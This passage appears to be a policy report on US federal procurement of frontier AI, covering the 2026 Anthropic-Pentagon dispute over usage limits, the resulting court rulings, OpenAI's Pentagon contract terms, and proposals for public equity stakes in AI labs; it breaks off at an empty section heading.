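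Dropping an AI lab's model can set an agency back, as the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shows. FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* reports that the department gave its staff ChatGPT and then, a couple of months later, Claude. When Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic in February 2026, HHS switched Claude off. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts," according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*.

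But the dollar offer can't have caused most of that dependence, because 18 months earlier the offer was still about a year away. The loss came from the work employees had put into adapting the product, and a low price probably speeds up such work without being necessary for it. HHS was also able to switch Claude off despite that loss. By October it had given Anthropic a new award without competition, an unusual step that agencies normally have to justify by explaining why no other supplier would do. The department's dependence may have helped Anthropic win the account back.

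### From a flat fee to paying by use

Under the offers that replaced the dollar deals, the labs profit more when agencies use their models more. In an agreement that GSA announced in September 2026, OpenAI charges agencies by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes. Agencies get 50 percent off for 27 months, with no minimum purchase. Anthropic agreed to a similar deal a month later, at 40 percent off.

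Usage pricing makes budgets harder to plan. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites the research firm Gartner's complaint that suppliers don't clearly explain how they count and bill tokens. A Forrester analyst noted that a few heavy users can account for a large share of the bill. Usage pricing is especially awkward for an agency whose staff learned to use AI when extra questions cost it nothing.

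A percentage discount also lets the lab set the list price. That could work in the government's favor, since OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI capability was falling about tenfold every year. If prices keep falling, an agency would do better paying half of next year's price than locking in this year's. The agency could still spend more if employees switch to newer models or give AI agents long tasks that use far more tokens than a chat.

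A lab that expects its position to improve might offer low prices, but it would have little reason to commit to them for long. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both promised discounts for more than two years, while the government did not commit to buying anything. The labs may have expected growing use to make up for the discounts, or the government may have had more bargaining power.

### Whether money explains the effort

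The Pentagon's ceilings are small compared with what the labs earn elsewhere. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that rate, the company earns $200 million in about 26 hours.

The agreement was worth more to Anthropic, relative to its revenue, when it signed. Spread evenly over two years, $200 million is $25 million a quarter, which was nearly 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and would have been about 0.15 percent a year later. Both percentages assume that the Pentagon spends the full amount, which it was never obliged to do.

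The civilian market is also small at the old prices. GSA says its AI agreements expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. If one lab sold all of them subscriptions at $191 a year, it would take in about $670 million, roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in late 2026. The labs would have to share that market, and Google was still offering its product for 47 cents.

Future federal revenue is therefore a better explanation than current revenue for the effort that Anthropic put into Washington. Agents that process tax returns or benefit claims could use far more computing than a chatbot subscription, and the government might eventually pay much more for them than $191 per user. Federal approval can also help a lab sell to other customers. OpenAI's new discount is open to state, local and tribal governments, and knowing that a product has passed a federal security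 review may reassure a bank or hospital.

Even a company that had never thought about nationalization would have reason to pursue all of this. The small sums suggest that the labs wanted something besides immediate income, but the purchasing record can't show whether they wanted influence over the state or more business from it.

### What the government gained

The government also used the labs' eagerness to its advantage, getting four suppliers to offer their products for a dollar or less within two months. Some agencies then used the GSA offers to negotiate better contracts of their own. GSA also runs USAi, a service for evaluating different AI models, which makes it easier for agencies to compare a lab's product with its rivals' before renewing.

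GSA says the AI deals saved $1.4 billion. That is about $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees, more than twice the old yearly price of ChatGPT. Much of the saving is likely money agencies would never have spent, because they probably would not have bought several chatbots for the same employees at full price. The deals still gave agencies a year to use the products and find out what they were good for before paying for them.

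The labs kept competing after their first offers ran out. OpenAI and Anthropic began charging by use, but Google kept its price at 47 cents and extended the offer a second time in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). An agency that found its ChatGPT bill too high could move some of the work to Gemini for almost nothing, at least until the end of February. This limits how much any lab can gain from its users' habits.

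The government also has the advantage of writing the standard terms. GSA included its own AI terms and conditions in OpenAI's new agreement, partly to protect government data, and has been drafting a broader AI clause for federal contracts. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major objections to the first revision of that clause, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to its "unbiased AI principles."

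At each renewal, the government can add conditions like these without passing a law or buying a share in the lab. A lab can refuse them and give up the sale, but by then the government can buy from its rivals on the same price list.

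## The 2026 dispute over who decides how models are used

In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to add a contract term allowing it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon had used the model for about two years under limits that Anthropic set. Anthropic agreed to give up most of those limits but kept two. President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth then tried to cut the company off from the whole federal government and from every military contractor. The dispute is the most direct test of whether the terms a lab settles early will hold once the state wants different ones.

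### The limits Anthropic had in place

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin set out facts the two sides mostly agreed on. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets with no human involved.

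Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers, included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. After handing over a model, the company could not alter it or shut it off.

For a long time the Pentagon did not object to the restrictions. While they were in force, one of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its AI office signed the $200 million agreement in July 2025.

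The dispute began that fall, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic that it would have to remove all its restrictions and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." At this stage the Pentagon was setting terms for new work, as any customer may. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, but not the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

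Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a public statement on February 26. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argued that current models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defense. His objection to mass surveillance was more lasting. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought the law had not caught up with this.

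The same day, according to the German broadcaster DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said on social media that the military had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would have barely constrained the Pentagon. But the two sides disagreed about what the law already prohibited, since Amodei's main example was a legal practice. They also disagreed about who would decide unforeseen cases.

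### From negotiation to blacklisting

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. Lin describes these private talks as respectful throughout. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to one of its limits. Lin read this as an offer of flexibility, but Michael later cited it as evidence that Anthropic wanted to approve military operations.

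On January 9, Hegseth issued the memorandum that required "any lawful use" terms in the Pentagon's AI contracts. In the same section, he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism." That month, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the press began to cover the disagreement.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

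Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory," since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. But they make sense together as bargaining. The Pentagon would use the Act to try to take the model on its own terms, and the designation to punish Anthropic for withholding it. Using the Act this way was also legally doubtful, which may be why Hegseth carried out only the designation.

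The Pentagon sent revised wording on the night of February 25. According to an Anthropic spokesperson in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026), the new text was framed as a compromise but contained legal language that would let officials disregard the safeguards "at will." Amodei rejected the wording the next day. He said the Pentagon was entitled to choose other contractors and offered to help it switch to one without disrupting military operations.

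At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies like the Pentagon to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

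Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk afterward, on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The memorandum called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat. Yet on the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. The company expected to lose several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue if the measures stayed in place. Its revenue grew quickly that year, but a court had by then blocked most of the measures, so the growth doesn't show that they would have been harmless.

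### What OpenAI accepted

Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reports that Altman told OpenAI employees about a possible agreement with the Pentagon on the afternoon of February 27, just after Trump's order, and announced the deal that evening. Earlier in the week he had publicly supported Anthropic's position. He told staff that OpenAI would build its own safeguards and that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

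The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out part of the contract and claimed that the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Many of OpenAI's users and employees were unconvinced. On March 2, the company added language on surveillance that it had worked out with the Pentagon. Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026) quotes Altman's admission that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

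| Subject | What Anthropic had or sought | What OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any use its policy did not prohibit | "All lawful purposes," subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | No use in lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if legal | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; from March 2, no intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
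| Purchased personal data | Reportedly, a limit on using it for surveillance | From March 2, no deliberate tracking of Americans with such data |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate limit | No taking over decisions for which the same rules require human approval |
| Intelligence agencies | Lawful foreign intelligence work allowed | No use by Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement |
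| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic can't see into | In the cloud only, and not on devices such as drones |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, filters that OpenAI runs and updates, and OpenAI staff with clearances |

The largest difference is in the clause on weapons. Anthropic's limit applied regardless of the law, while OpenAI's applies only where a rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes many of those rules. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy," with no date.

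In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Kahn (2026) reports a similar view from Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock thought the contract seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing surveillance law but did not oblige it to keep its weapons policy. He also warned that nobody could judge the limits without reading the whole contract. OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing the full text.

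On surveillance, the amended agreement comes much closer to what Anthropic wanted. It covers purchased data, which was reportedly one of the main obstacles in Anthropic's talks. It also excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for now, an exclusion Anthropic had not asked for. But it prohibits only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. This wording doesn't seem to cover one of Anthropic's worries, that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

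OpenAI relied more on its technical controls than on the contract. Its head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, argued that usage policies alone guarantee nothing, and pointed out that Anthropic had supplied the military with models that lacked some of their usual safeguards. She had a point, since Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was following its policy. A company that runs its own model in the cloud can at least detect and refuse some misuse. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater."

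The same controls make the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic harder to understand. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic could not do this to a model it had already delivered. OpenAI kept more power to do so, because it can update the filters that determine which requests its model answers. The Pentagon would apparently let a supplier put technical limits on a model, as long as the supplier agreed in writing that the military could use it for any lawful purpose.

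On March 3, Altman told employees that operational decisions belong to the military and that OpenAI's staff have no say in them, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026). This is compatible with what he had said four days earlier. OpenAI decides how its model is built and what it will refuse, and the military decides which missions to use it for. This division is less clear in practice, because a refusal can stop a mission.

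Altman nevertheless opposed the government's treatment of Anthropic, his competitor. In a public question-and-answer session, he said it set "an extremely scary precedent," according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). OpenAI told the Pentagon that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and asked it to offer every lab the same terms as OpenAI.

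It is much harder to establish what Google and xAI agreed to. Hegseth's January memorandum covered any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services, so it applied to them too. His remark about vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that Google and xAI resisted less, but he named nobody and was trying to make Anthropic sign. Lin's account doesn't describe either company's terms. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sided with Anthropic, signing an open letter that urged their leaders to jointly refuse the Pentagon's demands. Some of them later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

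### The rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, and a designation under a law that covers the Pentagon's most sensitive computer systems. In the federal appeals court in Washington, it challenged a second designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

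The early rulings differed. On March 26, Lin blocked the measures before her until she could decide the case, but left the Pentagon free to replace Claude. On April 8, the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

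Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She relied largely on the timing and language of the government's actions. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and had raised no concern about supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei's public statement, and attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology as they did. According to Goldman, an OpenAI official gave staff a similar explanation on February 27, saying that Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly through his blog posts. That account is secondhand and comes from a competitor, but it predates the lawsuit.

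Lin also found that Anthropic had no fair chance to respond, and that the designation broke the statute. Congress had defined supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. By the time she ruled, the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to delivered models. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. It still argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to tamper with a model before delivery. Lin noted that this danger would have remained even if Anthropic had signed on February 27, although Hegseth had threatened the designation only if it refused.

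The appeals court ruled the opposite way on September 25, by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had acted reasonably. He accepted Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

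The two decisions are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on Hegseth's motive. In early September, the government told the appeals court that the designations were distinct actions under different laws, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported. One law can allow what another forbids. But both courts also had to consider whether Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for its speech, and they gave different answers in the same week.

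On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. As December began, no decision on the petition had been reported, and the September ruling stood.

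| Measure | What it did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Blocked in March and struck down in August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Blocked in March and struck down in August |
| Designation under the older law | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Blocked in March and struck down in August |
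| Designation under the 2018 act | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it | Upheld in September; rehearing requested |

Anthropic has therefore won back the right to sell to civilian agencies, and to military contractors for work outside their military contracts, but not its position as a Pentagon supplier. Even a complete victory might not restore that position, because both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier.

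### Who should decide

The main argument for letting the government decide on every lawful use is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a program, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Altman made this argument when he defended his own agreement. According to Kahn, he said he was "terrified" of AI companies behaving as though they were more powerful than the government.

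There is also a practical argument that a commander can't safely plan around a tool if its maker may object to the mission. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned group, filed a brief for the Pentagon in the appeals court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticized Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A military that buys from several labs could also have to follow several companies' rules at once.

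Michael's memorandum contained an example of this danger. He complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations, although their contract permitted that use. The complaint turned out to be based on a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

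A use can be lawful without elected representatives having considered or approved it, which weakens the democratic argument. Congress has set no substantive rules for military AI. The executive branch interprets the surveillance laws, often in secret, and writes its own policy on autonomous weapons. Under "any lawful use," the officials who want to use a model therefore decide much of what is allowed. A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for legislation, but in this case it made the issue public.

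Anthropic argues that a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe or wrong, and that the government may then buy elsewhere. This argument doesn't require companies to control military policy. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that if Claude didn't meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If a customer instead punishes a supplier for refusing terms, it discourages other suppliers from bargaining.

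The technology industry shared this concern. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the September ruling widened the range of conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their legal position. CCIA, a trade association, was not neutral, since it had supported Anthropic in court. But the concern is reasonable, because every contractor negotiates terms and few could survive without any federal customers long enough to win a lawsuit.

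The two principles conflict only when the government can't get what it needs elsewhere. If Hegseth was right that the Pentagon had many other vendors, it could have replaced Claude and had no need to stop contractors from using it in unrelated work. If Claude was irreplaceable, the government had a better case for compelling Anthropic to supply it, but little reason to remove it. The Pentagon could fairly say that it didn't want to rely on a model whose maker disagreed with it about acceptable uses. That justifies removing Claude from military systems, which is roughly what the surviving designation does, but not Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

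### How much the early ties protected Anthropic

Anthropic had cooperated earlier and more closely than most of its competitors. According to Amodei, it was the first frontier lab to put models on the government's classified networks and the first to build custom models for national security customers. The Pentagon still demanded new terms within months of signing a two-year agreement with the company. The Pentagon valued Anthropic's model because of this cooperation, but Anthropic had gained no right to keep its restrictions when the Pentagon wanted broader use.

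Early ties became more useful once the dispute reached court. The clearance, the security approvals and two years of praise for Claude helped persuade Lin that the Pentagon's fears were not genuine, though the appeals court was less convinced by this evidence. A lab without that history would have had more trouble showing that officials had trusted it until it criticized them.

The Pentagon's reliance on Claude also kept some communication with Anthropic going. The Pentagon needed up to six months to replace the model, and Michael kept negotiating after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its powerful new model, which the NSA was already starting to use. The prospect of a new model probably helped Anthropic more here than its record of cooperation.

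Rivals mattered more than anything the Pentagon had learned from working with Anthropic. Hegseth mentioned other vendors in the meeting where he made his threats, and three days later OpenAI gave him a replacement. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, told Nolan that the labs should have "closed ranks" but let the administration play them off against each other. OpenAI did ask the Pentagon to offer its terms to all labs, which could have set a common minimum standard, but those terms were weaker on autonomous weapons than the limit Anthropic was defending.

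OpenAI's experience also shows that a lab can reopen a deal, just as the state can. OpenAI obtained stricter surveillance terms three days after signing, when the Pentagon had just expelled one supplier and would have found it awkward to lose another. Public pressure probably also helped, since users were leaving ChatGPT for Claude and OpenAI's own researchers were criticizing the agreement. OpenAI might have got the same terms before signing if it had waited a few days.

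Going to court was slow but worthwhile for Anthropic. Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month, although her final decision took until late August. The courts could limit the punishment for refusing new terms, but they could not make the Pentagon keep the old ones. Congress has considered writing protection from such punishment into law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defense bill would prohibit the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. Under that law, a lab could reject an "any lawful use" term and risk only its Pentagon business.

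## Public money and public ownership

A frontier lab's largest costs are chips, buildings and electricity, and no federal contract has come close to covering them. In October 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs told the White House that the six announced sites of Stargate, the company's data center project, involved more than $400 billion of investment over three years (Lehane, 2025). The government can make building on this scale cheaper, and OpenAI spent much of 2025 suggesting ways to do so. In 2026 the discussion turned to what the public should own in return.

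### What each kind of support gives the state

With a loan guarantee, the state promises to repay a lender if the borrower can't. If a company borrows $10 billion for a data center and a guarantee cuts its interest rate from 9 percent to 5 percent, the company saves $400 million a year. If it has a one in ten chance of defaulting, and the state would then recover half the money, the guarantee costs taxpayers $500 million on average. The state usually reviews the project first, takes a claim on the assets and restricts what the borrower can do with its cash. It has little say over the business while the borrower keeps paying, but it may end up owning the data center after a default.

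Offtake is a promise to buy some of a project's future output, which for a data center means computing power. Banks lend more readily to a project that already has a customer. The state decides how to use the computing power it buys, but has no say over the rest.

A tax credit lowers a company's tax bill by a percentage of what it invests. It gives the state the least control, because any company that meets the conditions in the law can claim it and officials don't choose among them.

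A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned fund that invests public assets (Fortune, 2026). Norway's fund, for example, invests the country's oil wealth. Such a fund can lend money or buy shares, so its influence over a company depends on what it holds and whether it votes.

The Trump administration has asked for shares in return for grants. It acquired its Intel stake with grant money left over from the Biden years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026). In May 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies, including IBM, about $2 billion in exchange for shares. By July, the Council had counted 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion. By then, a lab that wanted a federal grant had to expect a request for equity.

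### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI endorsed several ways of financing AI infrastructure that it said the administration had already proposed. It argued that building data centers takes a lot of capital, "particularly for newcomers" competing with the established cloud companies. OpenAI was one of those newcomers, although it didn't ask for money for itself by name. In October, Lehane sent the White House science office a longer and more specific list.

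| Support | When OpenAI proposed it | Who would receive it | What the state would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment by a sovereign wealth fund | March | Companies building AI infrastructure | Unspecified, but probably shares or other claims |
| Offtake and guarantees | March | The same companies, as sellers of computing power | Computing power for its agencies |
| Tax credits, loans and other credit support | March | The same companies, and indirectly their lenders | Interest on any loans |
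| Priority orders for power equipment | March | Data center projects, which would move ahead of other buyers | No direct return |
| A broader manufacturing tax credit | October | Chip suppliers, makers of servers and grid parts, and owners of data centers | No direct return |
| Grants, cost-sharing, loans and loan guarantees | October | Manufacturers, including those of grid equipment and raw materials | Repayment of any loans |
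| A strategic reserve of raw materials | October | Producers of copper, aluminum, rare earths and chip materials | The stockpile |

The priority orders OpenAI wanted relied on compulsion rather than public money. Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government would have made manufacturers supply gas turbines, transformers and switchgear to data centers ahead of other customers. The manufacturers would still have been paid, but a utility or factory might have waited longer for a transformer. Eleven months later, the Pentagon threatened to use the same Act against Anthropic. OpenAI had asked for routine orders, which cover things a supplier already sells, so its request did not endorse forcing a lab to change its product. But it did ask the government to treat data centers as a matter of national defense, which would make it harder to argue later that the Act has nothing to do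 with AI companies.

Lehane's October letter was mainly about electricity. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51, and proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. Most of the help he requested would have gone to OpenAI's suppliers. The exception was the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which Congress had created for chip factories and Lehane wanted to extend to AI data centers.

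That extension could have been very expensive. The credit was about to rise from 25 to 35 percent of a qualifying investment. At 35 percent, it would have been worth up to $140 billion on Stargate's $400 billion, though some costs, such as land, probably would not have qualified. Much of the money would have gone first to companies like Oracle that build or own the sites, and OpenAI would have benefited through cheaper computing.

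### The "backstop" remark

At a Wall Street Journal conference on November 5, nine days after Lehane's letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described a more direct form of help. She said OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. A government "backstop," or guarantee, would lower the cost of the financing and let the company borrow more against the same equipment. If the project failed, the government would owe money to the lenders of OpenAI or its partners.

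The reaction was hostile, and that night Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. The next day David Sacks, the White House AI czar, ruled out a federal bailout for AI and said that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. Altman then posted that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States. He also thought it might make sense for governments to build and own computing capacity, as long as the benefit went to them and not to private companies.

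Altman's denial fits the October letter, which requested guarantees for manufacturers and a tax credit for data centers, but it is harder to reconcile with the March submission. "Guarantees" in that submission may mean guaranteed purchases, since OpenAI explained that the guarantees would show investors there was demand for American AI. But in the next item on the list, OpenAI supports using loans and "other vehicles" for "credit enhancement," a term for anything that makes a loan safer for the lender. A loan guarantee is a standard example, and this part of the submission was about paying for data centers.

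Altman also didn't reject the tax credit. In the earlier example, the guarantee on a $10 billion data center costs taxpayers $500 million on average. A 35 percent credit on the same building would cost $3.5 billion, whether or not the project failed. The odds of default in that example are invented, but default would have to be much more likely for the guarantee to cost as much as the credit. The guarantee caused more outrage, probably because it sounded like a bailout for one company, while any company building a data center could have claimed the credit.

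### The public wealth fund and its critics

In April 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans. Its ideas included tax reform, shorter working weeks and a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, then distribute the returns to citizens.

In March 2025, OpenAI had endorsed a sovereign wealth fund that would channel capital into AI infrastructure, while the fund proposed in April 2026 would channel AI companies' gains to the public. One fund could do both. In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but Columbia Gorge News noted in June 2026 that the government still had not established one.

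Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, made the harshest criticism of the paper. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes his argument that such large changes to society would need heavy political work and would not simply emerge as an alternative to regulation. On that reading, he wrote, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism." In other words, OpenAI could talk about remaking the economy while opposing the modest rules that legislators might pass.

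Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had evidence for part of this. He liked the paper's suggestions on audits and incident reporting, and thought it was better than OpenAI's earlier documents. But he pointed out that Leading the Future, a political group whose biggest donor was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was campaigning against Alex Bores. Bores was the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which requires incident reporting. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, was more sympathetic. She thought the paper set a useful agenda, but that OpenAI should not also decide the outcome.

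OpenAI seems not to have answered Leicht directly. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to challenge them. The company offered research grants of up to $100,000, plus free use of its models, and received more than 400 responses. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced awards to 14 independent projects.

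This answers the complaint that the paper was vague, but it doesn't address Leicht's main point, which was about where the industry puts its political effort. If all 14 projects got the maximum, OpenAI would spend $1.4 million in cash, while Leading the Future began with more than $100 million. Leicht had suggested using the industry's lobbying power to get policies like these passed, and a small research program is a poor substitute for that.

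### From half the stock to 5 percent

Senator Bernie Sanders made a much larger demand at the start of June in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He proposed a one-time 50 percent tax, which companies would pay in stock. He argued that AI companies had built their models on humanity's accumulated knowledge, largely without permission or payment, so the public should share the wealth. He supported his case by quoting OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund and Anthropic's suggestion of "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I."

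Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced his bill on June 18. It would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales and make those with other large businesses split off their AI operations. A seven-member commission would manage the shares. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, the president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

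Trump was surprisingly receptive. On June 5, he told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public," which would make the public a partner of the companies. He said he and Sanders held similar views on some of the economics. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump's remarks covered OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Fortune (2026), Vice President JD Vance also indicated in June that the White House would support government shareholdings in AI companies.

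The proposal under discussion came from OpenAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Altman first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025 and raised it again in Washington that week, during wider talks on AI regulation. OpenAI would donate shares to seed a public fund, so the government would not pay for them.

On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the US government a 5 percent stake and that the talks were at an early stage, according to the summary in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5 percent as well, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). That would have kept OpenAI from being the only lab to give up equity and put any lab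 that declined in an awkward position.

Anthropic was not part of these talks. In June, a person familiar with the matter said it was not discussing equity with the administration, and a Reuters source said the same in July, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports. The sources said only that there had been no talks, though Tech Times called this a refusal. Anthropic had not rejected the idea of public ownership. It had earlier proposed funds that would let states "acquire positions in AI-related assets," as The Washington Times (2026) quotes it, and Amodei had written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a basic income. A tax or a publicly run fund would apply to the whole industry under a law, whereas a donation would depend on what each company negotiated with the White House.

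By early December 2026, neither the government nor any of the leading labs had announced a transfer of shares.

### What 5 percent would be worth

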